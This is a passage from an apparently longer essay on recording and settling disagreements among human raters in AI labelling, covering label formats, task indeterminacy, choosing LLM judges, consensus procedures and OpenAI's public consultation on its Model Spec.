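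This objection is weaker for a labelling team. Software can combine the answers about each criterion, so Ruth never has to endorse a verdict she rejects. A metavote has another weakness if people can already see which method produces which result. In the contract case, Judge 1 wants the defendant to pay and could vote to count issues, while Judges 2 and 3 could vote to count outcomes. The metavote would then repeat the vote on liability. A labelling team can reduce this risk by choosing its method before anyone sees the items.

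Cohen adds that voting on issues may only move the paradox down a level. Judges who vote separately on an issue may disagree about the precedent behind it, then about an earlier precedent behind that one. A team that votes on "unsafe" could likewise disagree about whether the reason is the dose, the user's age or the other medicines the user takes.

### How often does the paradox occur?

Before Cohen's article, scholars had found roughly twenty paradoxes in the Supreme Court's history. Cohen identified eleven more in cases that at first seemed to involve only one issue. The justices in these cases disagreed about both whether an earlier decision applied and whether it was still good law. In 2007, for example, the court considered whether taxpayers could challenge government spending that allegedly supported religion. An earlier decision, *Flast v. Cohen*, had allowed such a challenge to spending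 authorised by Congress, but this spending came from the executive branch.

| | Is *Flast* good law? | Does it cover this spending? | Can the taxpayers sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four justices | yes | yes | yes |
| Three justices | yes | no | no |
| Two justices | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes (7–2) | yes (6–3) | no (5–4) |

The parties had not asked the court to overrule *Flast*. The two justices in the third row raised that question themselves, and Cohen argues that they might otherwise have had to side with the taxpayers. Parties directly urged the court to overrule a precedent in only four of the eleven cases.

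Friedman and Weymark looked for further examples among decisions from 2010 to 2018. Nineteen cases had no majority opinion, and only one of them plausibly contained Cohen's paradox, depending on how one reads an opinion by Justice Scalia.

These are small numbers for a court that has sat for more than two centuries, but the true total may be higher. A judge who thinks there was no contract need not discuss whether anyone breached it. Rogers counted about 150 cases, but the justices gave incomplete reasons in many of them, and by Cohen's account Rogers could list only 14, or possibly 16, definite paradoxes up to 1990. Judges may also deliberately withhold their view on the second issue, because stating it could expose a paradox and lead colleagues to change their votes.

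A rater who has found one prohibited feature may stop looking for others, so an unticked box on a labelling form may mean "no" or "didn't check". If a developer treats every blank as a "no", criteria will lose majorities they should have had, and the count of verdicts and the count of reasons will seem to conflict more often than they do.

The Supreme Court's record is a poor guide to how often this happens in labelling. The court mostly chooses difficult cases, while most items in a labelling project may be easy. But a long list of criteria creates more opportunities for conflict. Suppose a rule prohibits three features, and three raters each report any given feature 30 percent of the time, independently of the other raters and features. The two counts will then conflict on about 21 percent of items. Real raters usually notice the same obvious problems, which should lower that figure. Jiang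 and colleagues found that raters sometimes choose the same label for very different reasons, which suggests that it won't be zero.

### Agreeing without shared reasons

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people agree on a result but not on the theory behind it. These agreements let people with deep disagreements decide practical questions together without giving up their principles. They also save time and leave room for views to change. Dietrich and List connect the idea with voting only on conclusions, which lets people keep their reasons private.

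That approach suits an oversight team that has to decide quickly whether to block one response. Ruth, Omar and Lena all want to block the advice about sleeping tablets, and arguing for an hour about the word "relax" wouldn't change the decision. The approach also works reasonably well for a series of similar responses. If condescending responses are nearly always unsafe and misleading too, the three will keep agreeing, and a model trained on their verdicts will usually do what they want.

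The overseers stop agreeing when their reasons lead to different verdicts on a new case. Suppose the chatbot now says, "Relax. The leaflet says one tablet is the limit, so don't take another." Omar and Lena approve the advice because it is safe and accurate, while Ruth rejects it for the same reason as before. No one could have predicted this split from the earlier unanimous verdict alone, and a model trained on that verdict could learn to favor or avoid such replies.

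The agreement also does little to help the chatbot's developer improve the original response. If the developer removes "relax", Ruth is satisfied but Omar and Lena still reject the response. Adding a suitable warning about the dose satisfies Omar too, so the response passes by 2 to 1 with the unsupported claim about "most people" still in it. Fixing the claim and the tone instead would also be enough to pass, but would leave the unsafe advice in place. Fixing any two of the three problems satisfies the majority, although no rater thinks the rule permits any of them.

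## How should a dispute about the task be recorded?

When raters disagree on an item, the record should include each rater's verdict, any other verdicts that rater would accept, and the interpretation of the instruction behind each verdict. Most datasets record much less, and shorter formats can produce identical entries for disputes that need different remedies.

Suppose ten moderators review three comments on the forum that bans slurs, and each time six vote to remove the comment and four vote to keep it:

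| Comment | Why the moderators split | What the forum should do |
|---|---|---|
| A long comment aims a slur at somebody in its last line | All ten would remove it if they saw the slur, but four stop reading too soon | Show the last line to the four and correct their labels |
| A comment quotes a slur to condemn it | Six think the ban covers quotations and four think it doesn't | Decide what the ban covers |
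| A comment calls people from a nearby village "bumpkins" | All ten think the word could reasonably count as a slur or as an ordinary insult, but the form accepts only one answer | Accept both verdicts, or choose a default |

Adding moderators would help only with the missed slur. If each moderator has a 60 percent chance of reading to the last line, a majority of 100 would get the verdict right about 97 percent of the time. A clear majority might also vote to remove the quotation, but that would only show which interpretation is more popular.

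### What each format can express

The table shows what each of six formats would record for the same three comments. The last row assumes that the forum has written down two readings of the ban, one that covers quotations and one that exempts them.

| Format | Missed slur | Quoted slur | "Bumpkins" | Answers from ten moderators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | Remove | Remove | Remove | 10 |
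| Label distribution | 60% remove | 60% remove | 60% remove | 10 |
| Label per rater | Names of the four who kept it | Names of the four who kept it | Names of the four who kept it | 10 |
| Response set | 6 accept only "remove", 4 only "keep" | The same, unless some accept both readings | 10 accept both | 20 |
| Answers per criterion, plus a verdict | 6 see a slur, 4 don't | All see a slur and a quotation | All are unsure whether it's a slur | 40, with three criteria |
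| Verdict under each reading | 6–4 under both | 10–0 to remove under one, 10–0 to keep under the other | 6–4 under both | 20 |

A majority label takes little effort to produce and works well when a question has one clear answer, such as whether an image contains a bird (Plank, 2022, *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*). But many language tasks have several plausible answers, which Plank calls "human label variation" and distinguishes from error. She avoids the word "disagreement" because it implies that the views can't all hold. In the "bumpkins" case they can, since all ten moderators would accept either verdict.

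A label distribution preserves the size of the minority, and some reward models can learn to predict the distribution. But estimating it precisely takes many raters. With ten raters, the standard error on a 60 percent share is about 15 percentage points, and with 25 it is still about 10. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of open-ended requests to chatbots, collected 25 quality ratings for each of 750 responses, or 18,750 in all, compared with the 2,250 it would have needed at three per response.

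Keeping each rater's label takes no extra judging. Knowing who gave each label reveals little about a single comment, but over many comments it could show that the same four moderators keep every quotation. Researchers can later calculate a majority or a distribution from individual labels, but they can't recover those labels from a majority. Plank therefore urges researchers to release individual labels, even for a small part of a dataset, along with details such as rater identifiers and the time each label took. Publishing personal details can expose raters, so she recommends it only where researchers can do it responsibly.

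A response set contains every verdict a rater considers reasonable, so it distinguishes "bumpkins", for which moderators tick both verdicts, from the other two comments. It doesn't distinguish the missed slur from the quoted one if every moderator accepts only one verdict on each. If moderators recognise that colleagues could reasonably read the ban differently, they may tick both verdicts for the quoted slur too, and its response sets will look like those for "bumpkins".

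The wording of the form matters too. According to survey research cited in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026), people told to "select all that apply" tend to choose the first plausible option and think less about the rest. In the paper's own study of image labels, 480 participants instead answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each label separately. Moderators would likewise answer separately whether somebody could reasonably remove the comment and whether somebody could reasonably keep it.

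Recording an answer for each criterion takes the most work, but in this example it distinguishes all three comments. The forum still needs a separate verdict, because Balagopalan's experiments showed that people who answer questions about features may reach different results from people who apply a rule.

If moderators record a verdict under each reading, and the forum later decides to exempt quotations, it can look up the verdicts for that reading without relabelling anything. However, somebody has to notice and write down both readings beforehand. If a few moderators thought that only quotations from news reports were exempt, they could not record that view unless the form allowed for it.

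### Ambiguity and vagueness

The quoted slur and "bumpkins" show two ways an instruction can fail to determine a verdict. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) calls an instruction *ambiguous* if it provides too little information to identify a single interpretation, and *vague* if it doesn't make clear where to draw the line. A ban on slurs is ambiguous if it doesn't mention quotations, and vague if it doesn't specify how insulting a word must be to count as a slur. Either problem can make an item *indeterminate*, meaning it has more than one correct response.

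Their example asks whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American might take "Cheesehead" as an affectionate name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers, an American football team, and answer no. A Dutch rater might know it as a slur from the Second World War and answer yes. Knowing who was speaking might settle the answer, so the missing information is partly about the item itself. Ambiguity in this sense is therefore broader than disagreement about what an instruction means.

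The paper defines an item's *valid response set* as every response that is correct on at least one reasonable interpretation. This combines interpretations across people, unlike the response set of a single rater. For "Cheesehead", it contains both yes and no. A model's score against gold labels and its true performance are then:

gold score = P(model's response = gold label)

true performance = P(model's response is in the valid response set)

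Suppose a classifier labels 100 comments. Eighty have one correct verdict, and the classifier gets 72 of them right. The other 20 are like "bumpkins", with two valid verdicts but only one gold label each, and the classifier matches the gold label on 10. It scores 82 percent against the gold labels, but 92 percent of its verdicts are correct, because either verdict is valid for those 20 comments.

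Guerdan and colleagues confirmed this pattern with randomly generated data, where gold labels underestimated performance by more as the share of indeterminate items grew. If every gold label is valid, scoring against them can't overestimate performance, because any response that matches a valid label is also valid. But if most moderators missed a slur and made "keep" the gold label, a classifier that also missed it would be wrongly scored as correct.

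Finding every valid response can be expensive, so the paper proposes using partial information to calculate a range for true performance. If the developer in the example knows only that 20 percent of the comments are indeterminate, the classifier's true performance could be anywhere from 82 to 100 percent, because all 18 comments on which it missed the gold label could be among the indeterminate ones. If the developer also knows which 20 comments are indeterminate and that both verdicts are valid for each, true performance is exactly 92 percent.

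The paper suggests sorting items by how much raters agree and treating those below some cutoff as indeterminate. This would be risky for the forum, because the missed slur has the same 6–4 split as "bumpkins". A classifier could keep a comment that attacks somebody with a slur, and the scoring would not count that as an error.

### Forced choice and response sets

In a later paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), the same research group examines how the rating format affects the choice of a judge model. They compare response sets with *forced choice*, in which a rater has to select one option.

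An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), calls a task *underspecified* if raters have fewer options than there are possible response sets. The forum's form has two options, "remove" and "keep", but there are three possible response sets, because a moderator might accept only "remove", only "keep", or both. An "either is reasonable" button would fix this, provided the instructions told moderators to use it whenever they accepted both verdicts.

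Without that button, the forum can't work out the response sets from the votes. Leaving aside slips,

share who vote "keep" = k + f × b

where k is the share who accept only "keep", b is the share who accept both verdicts, and f is the chance that somebody who accepts both will choose "keep". The forum knows only that the total is 0.4. For the quoted slur, if every moderator accepts only one verdict, k = 0.4 and b = 0. For "bumpkins", k = 0, b = 1 and f = 0.4. If k = 0.2, b = 0.5 and f = 0.4, the total is again 0.4. More votes would make the total more precise but wouldn't separate its parts.

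The difference matters if the forum has a policy of keeping any comment that at least 70 percent of moderators think could reasonably stay. Only 40 percent voted to keep the "bumpkins" comment, but all ten accept that verdict, so the policy protects it. Suppose the forum is choosing between two judge models to apply this policy:

| | Forced choice | Verdicts accepted | Decision under the policy |
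|---|---|---|---|
| Ten moderators | Remove, by 6–4 | Both | Keep |
| Judge A | Remove | Only "remove" | Remove |
| Judge B | Keep | Both | Keep |

Judge A looks better under forced choice because it matches the moderators' majority, but Judge B accepts the same verdicts as the moderators and makes the decision the policy requires.

### How the format changed which judge looked best

Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks covering properties such as toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. They wanted to know whether the judge that agreed best with people would also do well at deciding which outputs to allow or suppress, and at estimating how common a property was among a model's outputs.

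Each judge answered every item repeatedly in both formats. The human data contained only forced choices, so the researchers had to model people's response sets using a parameter β, the probability that a rater who chose the negative option would also accept the positive one. If "keep" is the positive option and β is 0.5, half of the six moderators who voted to remove a comment would also accept keeping it. The share who accept "keep" would be 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. The researchers tried a range of values for β, based on the range they had measured among the judges.

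A judge selected for its agreement with people's forced choices could perform up to 31 percent worse than the one selected using response sets. In one example from the notes published with the paper's code, the best judge was OpenAI's o3-mini, which the standard forced-choice method ranked fourth.

This happened because judges chose between acceptable answers in different ways. In the earlier version, which tested eight models, estimates of β for rating the fluency of summaries ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across judges. GPT-3.5 Turbo looked best on that task by one measure of how closely its ratings matched the distribution of people's ratings, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet was best at estimating the share of fluent summaries. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo would have added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate.

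Another measure based on label distributions selected judges nearly as well as response sets did until β reached about 0.2 to 0.3. So a label distribution may be enough when few raters would accept a verdict they didn't choose, but a developer needs at least some response sets to know whether that is true.

Developers don't have to collect response sets for every item. In the simulations, 100 items with both kinds of rating were enough to estimate how the two formats were related, and judges selected with that estimate performed almost as well as those selected with complete response sets. The estimate depends on the assumption that raters who accept the same verdicts choose between them at the same rates. If Ruth always gives borderline comments the benefit of the doubt and Omar never does, an estimate based on Ruth's ratings may not apply to Omar's.

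These experiments give good evidence that the format can change a ranking of judges, but weaker evidence about how often it would do so with real response sets from people. It is also uncertain how much effort raters would need. The notes with the code suggest that accepting both verdicts may be easier than choosing one when there are two or three options, but long lists could take raters more time.

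### What annotation teams do

Teams often need a single label for an item even when they doubt that it has a single correct one. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey and colleagues interviewed ten researchers in North America who had worked on annotation projects. Three described items that they thought were genuinely ambiguous but that needed one gold label for later work. Deciding whether to combine labels was the main difficulty interviewees reported at that stage.

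Eight of the ten had checked a sample of labels by hand, seven had calculated agreement between annotators, and four had compared annotators' labels with gold labels. The manual checks were usually informal and undocumented. Several people aimed for high agreement because outsiders expected it, even when they thought agreement was a poor guide to quality.

Efforts to raise agreement can also remove information. One interviewee had labelled court transcripts for gender stereotypes, and interruptions made it hard to tell whether an exchange should count once or three times. The team labelled longer passages to increase agreement, so a claim repeated three times counted only once. The interviewee saw this as a loss, because a claim may influence people more when they hear it repeatedly.

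Harvey and colleagues suggest remedies for each of their five sources of annotation problems. The examples here apply the sources to the forum:

| Source | Example | Suggested remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Moderators stop reading before the slur | Retrain annotators, give them feedback or filter them out |
| Ambiguity | The ban doesn't mention quotations | Improve the instructions or refine the labelling scheme |
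| Impossibility | The stored comment is missing its second half | Process the data again or filter out the item |
| Subjectivity | Moderators' own values affect how offensive they find "bumpkins" | Improve the instructions or refine the labelling scheme |
| Identity | A language model answers questions meant to collect people's preferences | Filter out annotators from outside the intended group |

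Harvey and colleagues use "ambiguity" for any gap in the instructions, including what Guerdan's group calls vagueness. They class missing information about the item as impossibility. A team that records "ambiguous" as the cause of a dispute should therefore say which definition it is using.

The paper recommends two additions to a labelling project. The first is an option to mark an item as impossible to label, which would help separate gaps in the data from gaps in the instructions. The second is having annotators label some items again, which the paper suggests could help separate ambiguity from subjectivity. Repeats alone probably can't do that, because a moderator with a firm view about how to treat quotations will repeat a verdict as reliably as one with a firm dislike of the word "bumpkins".

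Few projects ask annotators to label the same item twice. Harvey and colleagues cite Abercrombie and colleagues (2025), who found that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in a major archive of language research reported measuring whether annotators agreed with their own earlier labels. One interviewee said of annotators checking their own work, "I don't know that that's ever been done."

### An example record

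Here is an invented record for the comment that quotes a slur, with the moderators numbered M1 to M10. "Evidence" means research supports collecting the information, though this exact field may not have been tested. "Proposal" means the case for the field rests mainly on reasoning.

| Field | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| What the moderators saw | The full comment and the post it answers, with no votes or AI suggestions | Evidence |
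| Instructions | Slur ban, version 3 | Evidence |
| Verdicts | M1–M6 remove, M7–M10 keep | Evidence |
| Verdicts accepted | M1–M5 only "remove", M7–M9 only "keep", M6 and M10 both | Evidence, mostly from simulations |
| Certainty, from 1 to 6 | M6 and M10 gave 3, everyone else gave 5 or 6 | Proposal |
| Reasons | M2: "The ban says any slur." M8: "He's objecting to the word." | Evidence |
| Criteria | Contains a slur: 10 yes. Quotes it to condemn it: 10 yes. Aims it at somebody: 10 no | Proposal |
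| Second look after four weeks | All ten repeated their verdicts | Evidence |
| Readings | A: the ban covers every appearance of a slur. B: it exempts quotations that condemn the slur | Proposal |
| Verdict under each reading | A: remove, 10–0. B: keep, 10–0 | Proposal |
| Type of dispute | Task: does the ban cover quotations? | Proposal |
| Status | Open, and left out of training until the forum decides | Proposal |

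*GEB-Bench* (2026), a test in which people matched stories, images and mathematical statements to abstract patterns, shows why the first two fields matter. The researchers added Chinese translations to the form after four submissions but didn't record which version each submission used. They did record whether the person had already seen the intended answer. People chose only that answer in 86.1 percent of submissions made without seeing it and 60.0 percent of those made after seeing it. They may have looked it up mainly when an item was hard, so the gap doesn't show that seeing it changed their choices. Without that field, nobody could have separated the two groups. The strongest evidence for recording the instructions is Röttger's experiment with detailed guidelines.

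Davani's models of individual annotators support keeping each overseer's verdict, and Weber-Genzel's second round supports collecting their reasons. Studies that showed people the same chatbot responses twice support having overseers judge the same response a second time.

Riedler and colleagues asked each of the five people who judged an item for a label, a short reason and a certainty score from 1 to 6. This shows that collecting certainty scores is practical, but not that the scores help distinguish kinds of dispute. In another study, five annotators labelled texts under three stated criteria, which is close to giving a verdict under each reading. But those criteria were part of the study's design, whereas the forum would have to work out its readings from moderators' reasons.

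The "type of dispute" field is a conclusion drawn from the other fields, so the forum should be able to revise it. In this record, the moderators agree on every criterion, repeat their verdicts and switch together when the reading changes. A missed slur or a careless vote is unlikely to explain that pattern.

Moderators should give their ordinary verdicts before they see the criteria or the two readings. They should also answer independently. Otherwise, one moderator may persuade the others, and the record won't show how each of the ten first understood the ban.

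With three criteria and two readings, each moderator gives 11 answers, so this record contains 110 answers about one comment. A forum couldn't do that for everything it labels, but it could make a full record for one clear example of each dispute and link similar comments to it. If the forum then decided that the ban exempts quotations, it could review the labels on all the linked comments, including those where the original panel happened to agree.

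## Who should settle a dispute about the task, and how?

Whoever has authority over the point in dispute should settle it. A user can say what they asked for, and a developer can say what its own rules mean. When a rule favors one side of a contested social norm, the people it affects should have a say too. Raters are well placed to find out what a dispute is about, but if they settle it among themselves, they may be setting policy without being asked to. Some disputes don't need settling, because the developer can use both answers.

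### Repair the task or keep the disagreement?

Oortwijn, Ossenkoppele and Betti (2021), in *Interrater Disagreement Resolution*, argue that disagreement between annotators is a sign that the task is badly designed or described, unless the researchers want to collect different viewpoints. They discuss an earlier project in which annotators of "missiles explode" chose "some", "most" or "all". "Some" makes sense if the question is which missiles actually blow up, and "most" or "all" if it is which ones could. The instructions should specify which to consider. Even then, it may be unclear how to treat a faulty missile, which was built to explode but can't. Oortwijn and colleagues also object to discarding disputed items, because that leaves the correct output undefined in the cases where people were unsure.

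Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021) take the opposite view in *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*. They trace disagreement to differences between people, ambiguity in the item, and the circumstances in which people judge it, including lapses of attention. They argue that removing disagreement from a dataset may improve a model's score but hides what the task is really like. They prefer to compare the model's predicted probabilities with the spread of human labels. In a 2021 competition on language and image datasets, models that took disagreement into account nearly always came closest to that spread. Matching the spread doesn't show why people disagreed, and neither do reward models that predict how raters will split.

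The two positions are closer than they sound. Oortwijn and colleagues make an exception for research into viewpoints, and Basile and colleagues assume that the task is properly defined to begin with. They differ most over tasks where the instructions are clear but people's values differ, such as judging whether a post is hateful. Oortwijn's group would tell annotators whose perspective to adopt, while Basile's group would keep each annotator's own. As with Röttger's descriptive and prescriptive paradigms, which is better depends on what the labels are for:

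| Purpose | What to do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcing a forum's ban on slurs | Repair the instruction | Users need one rule that they can follow |
| Testing software that finds deadlines in contracts | Repair the instruction | The test needs a defined correct output |
| Finding out what different groups consider offensive | Keep the disagreement | The differences are the result |
| Choosing how formal a chatbot should be | Keep the disagreement, then set a default | Tastes differ, and users can change the setting |

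Kraus and Kroll instead sort tasks by their content. They would resolve disagreements about how often a name appears in a document, but preserve disagreements about whether language is sexist, because people have to draw on their own beliefs to judge that. This distinction is a useful first guess, but a task's purpose can override it. For example, a website that suspends people for sexist comments needs one standard, even if the judgment is personal.

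A repair also has to come from someone able to make it. *Get Their Hands Dirty, Not Mine* (Zhu and Rzeszotarski, 2024) describes two hypothetical projects. In the first, researchers ask for annotations that "represent a good output from a chatbot" and give no further instructions, so the annotators can only guess what the researchers want. In the second, annotators use ChatGPT although the researchers told them not to. Both projects end up with poor data, but hiring more careful annotators would help only with the second. The two faults can also combine, for example if an annotator in the first project uses ChatGPT because they believe that is how to find good chatbot output.

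### What discussion can resolve

The obvious remedy is to have the raters talk to each other. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* with 316 crowd workers and two tasks. In one, workers decided whether an Amazon review was sarcastic, with no definition of sarcasm. In the other, they decided whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a place, using an official definition.

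The workers first labelled items alone. The researchers then put them in groups of three, each with one dissenter, to discuss the disputed items by text chat. After two rounds, each worker privately chose a final label or marked the item "irresolvable". They also said why they thought the group had disagreed.

Groups of workers were less likely to agree when members blamed their disagreement on a fuzzy definition, contradictory evidence or the subjectivity of the item. In the researchers' statistical model, if everybody in a group blamed a fuzzy definition, the odds of agreement were about 77 percent lower than if nobody did (1 − e^−1.45). This fits the idea that discussion resolves oversights more easily than differences in standards. However, members gave these reasons after the discussion, so some may have blamed the definition because they had failed to agree. Disagreements in the sarcasm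 task were not significantly harder to resolve than those in the other task.

On 25 sentences with known answers, workers who had discussed the items were more accurate than workers who had only reconsidered alone or seen how others had voted. The comparison groups had only 24 and 26 people. Workers' comments suggest that discussion helped because some pointed out details others had missed and some went back to the official definition.

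Groups in these discussions were more likely to agree when one member wrote much more than another, and when they agreed on an item with a known answer, they were also more likely to be right. The talkative member may often have been the one who had noticed something. This is reassuring for anyone worried that confident or talkative people spoil discussions about answers, but it is little evidence about disputes over what "sarcastic" should mean. In those disputes, a talkative member might impose a standard, and there is no known answer to reveal it.

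Schaekermann and colleagues also looked for groupthink, the tendency to fall in with the group. Groups that began with a two-to-one split were about as likely to end with the majority's label as not, and the researchers conclude that their procedure discouraged groupthink. But the groups that didn't end with the majority's label include those that never agreed as well as those that the dissenter won over. The result could have been the same if nearly all of these groups had stayed divided and dissenters had won over hardly anyone. A fairer test would compare how often majorities and minorities persuaded the other side.

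Pay can create false agreement too. Schaekermann's workers could earn an extra 50 cents for each item on which the whole group reached the correct answer, so a lone dissenter had a reason to give in. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on annotation, describes workers who give the answers they think the requester wants because they fear losing money. Such a rater may accept a colleague's reading of the task without believing it is right. Keeping final votes private and paying raters for taking part, whatever the outcome, would reduce the pressure.

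### A procedure for reaching consensus

Oortwijn and colleagues turn discussion into a procedure with six steps, which they number from zero:

0. Decide on the research question and the annotation task.
1. Write the guidelines, including an "ambiguous" option that requires annotators to say what is unclear.
2. Agree on definitions of the key concepts.
3. Have everybody label the items independently.
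4. Compare the labels.
5. Find the cause of each disagreement and resolve it, returning to an earlier step if necessary.

The guidelines can change during annotation, but the task has to stay the same, so if the annotators find that they can't agree on what the task is, they have to start again.

The table draws on two projects by academic annotators. Its examples come from a project in which annotators judged whether paragraphs by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine contained evidence about his theory of knowledge. Its percentages come from a project in which annotators judged how sources were chosen for articles on the history of philosophy and how broad the articles' claims were.

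| Cause | Example | Remedy | Share of disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task or guidelines | Quine describes other philosophers' views | Add a rule that such paragraphs don't count as evidence | 21% |
| Different expertise | A passage uses the term "first philosophy" without explaining it | Agree on what the term means and relabel the passages that contain it | 10% |
| Inconsistency | An annotator scores two equivalent passages differently | Ask the annotator to reconsider | 62% |
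| Different interpretations of the text | An annotator thinks Quine is defending a view that he may only be mentioning | Have the annotators argue their case | 0% |
| Simple mistake | An annotator gives an obvious passage the wrong score | Correct it | 7% |

Even in a project that treated disagreement as a sign of a badly described task, the annotators attributed 69 percent of their disagreements to inconsistency or simple mistakes. Some of the inconsistency may have come from unclear definitions, since an annotator without a firm definition can easily apply different standards at different times. The annotators had not defined "wide-scope" claims in advance, for example, and discovered during discussion that they understood the term differently. Kappa was about 0.45 on the two questions about such claims, compared with 0.71 for the whole project.

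The annotators settled those disagreements one at a time. Oortwijn and colleagues point out that this wasn't enough, because articles everyone had agreed on might now deserve a different label. Once a definition changes, someone has to check every item it could affect.

In the Quine project, kappa rose from about 0.65 to 1, but the procedure requires annotators to keep going until they agree. The final kappa therefore doesn't show that new annotators would reach the same labels from the written guidelines. Both projects also relied on small teams of experts who could meet and argue, and the researchers accept that crowdsourcing platforms are poorly suited to this.

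If a team still can't agree, it can appoint what Oortwijn and colleagues call a "dictator" to make the final decision. They advise strongly against this because a forced decision hides the fault in the instructions. Their objection is convincing if the dictator only fills in the missing labels, but less so if that person rewrites the instruction and publishes the reason, because everybody can then see what was unclear and how the instruction changed. Oortwijn and colleagues recommend that teams report any disagreements that remain.

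### Bringing in somebody else

Raters can also prepare a decision for someone else to make. *Revolt* (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017) addresses the problem that writing complete guidelines in advance is often impractical, even for concepts that seem simple. In this system, crowd workers explain the items they disagree about and sort them into categories, and the requester decides afterwards how to label each category.

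On the forum that bans slurs, moderators might sort the disputed comments into quotations that condemn a slur, song lyrics, and comments in which people use a slur about themselves. The forum's owner could then make three decisions instead of several hundred, and could later change one without anyone rereading the comments. This works only if all the comments in a category should get the same decision. A single category for "quotations" would combine comments that object to a slur with comments that repeat it approvingly.

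Later systems build on the same idea. Park et al. (2024) gave 16 machine learning practitioners a tool for revising their categories with suggestions from crowd workers, and found that it helped them notice conflicts and unusual cases. Chen and Zhang (2023) use a form that measures disagreement between people separately from ambiguity in the item. Items with a lot of disagreement, for example because a rule is vague, go to a discussion that produces new guidelines, while ambiguous items, such as truncated comments, get more context.

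The most direct way to settle a dispute is to ask the person who wrote the instruction what it means. This can take just a minute, but that person can answer only so many questions. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), which describes a public consultation on the company's specification, the research team could find out what a rule was intended to mean during internal review. It couldn't do so when drafting proposals, a stage that involved hundreds of thousands of response rankings. Sending the instruction's writer one example of each kind of dispute makes better use of their time than sending every disputed item.

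Their answers can then serve as precedents. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) compares the company's Model Spec to a constitution, which can't anticipate every case and needs rulings to fill the gaps. The Model Spec contains short examples, usually with one response that follows a principle and one that breaks it. In one example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The acceptable response provides a plan, and the unacceptable one insists that the user first consider the ethics of the business.

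An example like this settles a question that a general principle about assuming good intentions might leave open, but it leaves unclear how far the ruling extends. One rater might apply it to any legal business, and another only to businesses as heavily regulated as tobacco. A useful precedent therefore needs to include the reason for its verdict. It also needs a way for later decisions to overrule it, or it could preserve a mistake, as court precedents sometimes do.

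### Who has authority over what?

The right person to ask depends on the dispute:

| Dispute | Who should decide | If nobody can ask them |
|---|---|---|
| Did the user want a brief answer about necklaces or a thorough one? | The user | Record each rater's assumption, and train the chatbot to ask or to offer both |
| Does a rule about accuracy cover what a science curriculum leaves out? | The developer that wrote the rule | Leave the item out of training until the developer decides |
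| May people use a slur about their own community? | The forum, after hearing from that community | Adopt a temporary rule and set a date to review it |

A user's authority has limits. OpenAI's "chain of command" ranks instructions from the company, from developers who build products on its models, and from users. Users can override many defaults, so the chatbot should generally comply when someone asks to be insulted for fun. They can't override the hard rules, such as the one against helping to build a bomb. A user can tell raters what they meant by a question about explosives, but can't decide whether the chatbot should answer it.

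A developer's authority over its specification is also limited. The developer can say what it meant by "harmful", and raters who work for it should apply that meaning. But this doesn't answer the objection that the definition treats some people unfairly. OpenAI itself writes that intelligence alone doesn't determine which trade-offs to make on questions of value.

The people a norm affects often know things that the developer doesn't, such as how their community uses a word. But they don't all agree, as Chance and colleagues found with slurs that target people's own communities. Consulting them can show a developer what a decision would affect, but someone still has to make it.

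*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) makes part of that choice explicit. The method starts with a dataset that records who gave each label. The developer decides how many seats on an imaginary jury go to people with particular characteristics. A model then fills the seats at random from the matching labellers, predicts how each would judge a new item, and averages the predictions. It repeats this many times and takes the median of the averages as the verdict.

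The choice of jury can decide the result. Suppose a comment reclaims a slur, and the model predicts that 70 percent of people in the community would keep the comment, compared with 30 percent of everyone else. On a jury of 12 with two seats for the community, an average of 4.4 jurors would keep it (2 × 0.7 + 10 × 0.3). With eight seats, the average would be 6.8. An ordinary majority vote involves the same kind of choice, but implicitly, because it counts whoever happened to label the data.

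A jury settles whose verdicts count, but it doesn't settle what the instruction means. If half the jurors think the ban covers quotations, that confusion will affect their predicted votes and therefore the result. The developer should therefore clear up any ambiguity in the instruction first, then use a jury for the differences that remain.

### How OpenAI takes outside advice

OpenAI has tried asking the public about its rules. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, published in February 2025, mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people. A consultation OpenAI reported that August also had about 1,000 participants, living in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Without reading the Model Spec, each participant ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, and explained their choices.

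OpenAI then had a model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty and fairness, and the disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 percent figure is hard to interpret. If it counts pairs of responses, guessing would score 50 percent. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had learned from human preference data, so it may have agreed with people for reasons unrelated to the text of the Model Spec. Where the model and a participant disagreed, the participant may have rejected the rule, or the model may have misread it.

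OpenAI used the disagreements to draft amendments and sorted them into two kinds, which closely match the distinction between unclear instructions and contested norms. Clarifications covered cases where the participants' preference fitted the existing principles but the wording allowed another interpretation. Changes of principle covered cases where their preference conflicted with the principles. In one approach, a model drafted amendments and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted amendments, and a model checked them against the participants' explanations. This second approach was slower, but the researcher picked up subtler points, such as that participants would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent.

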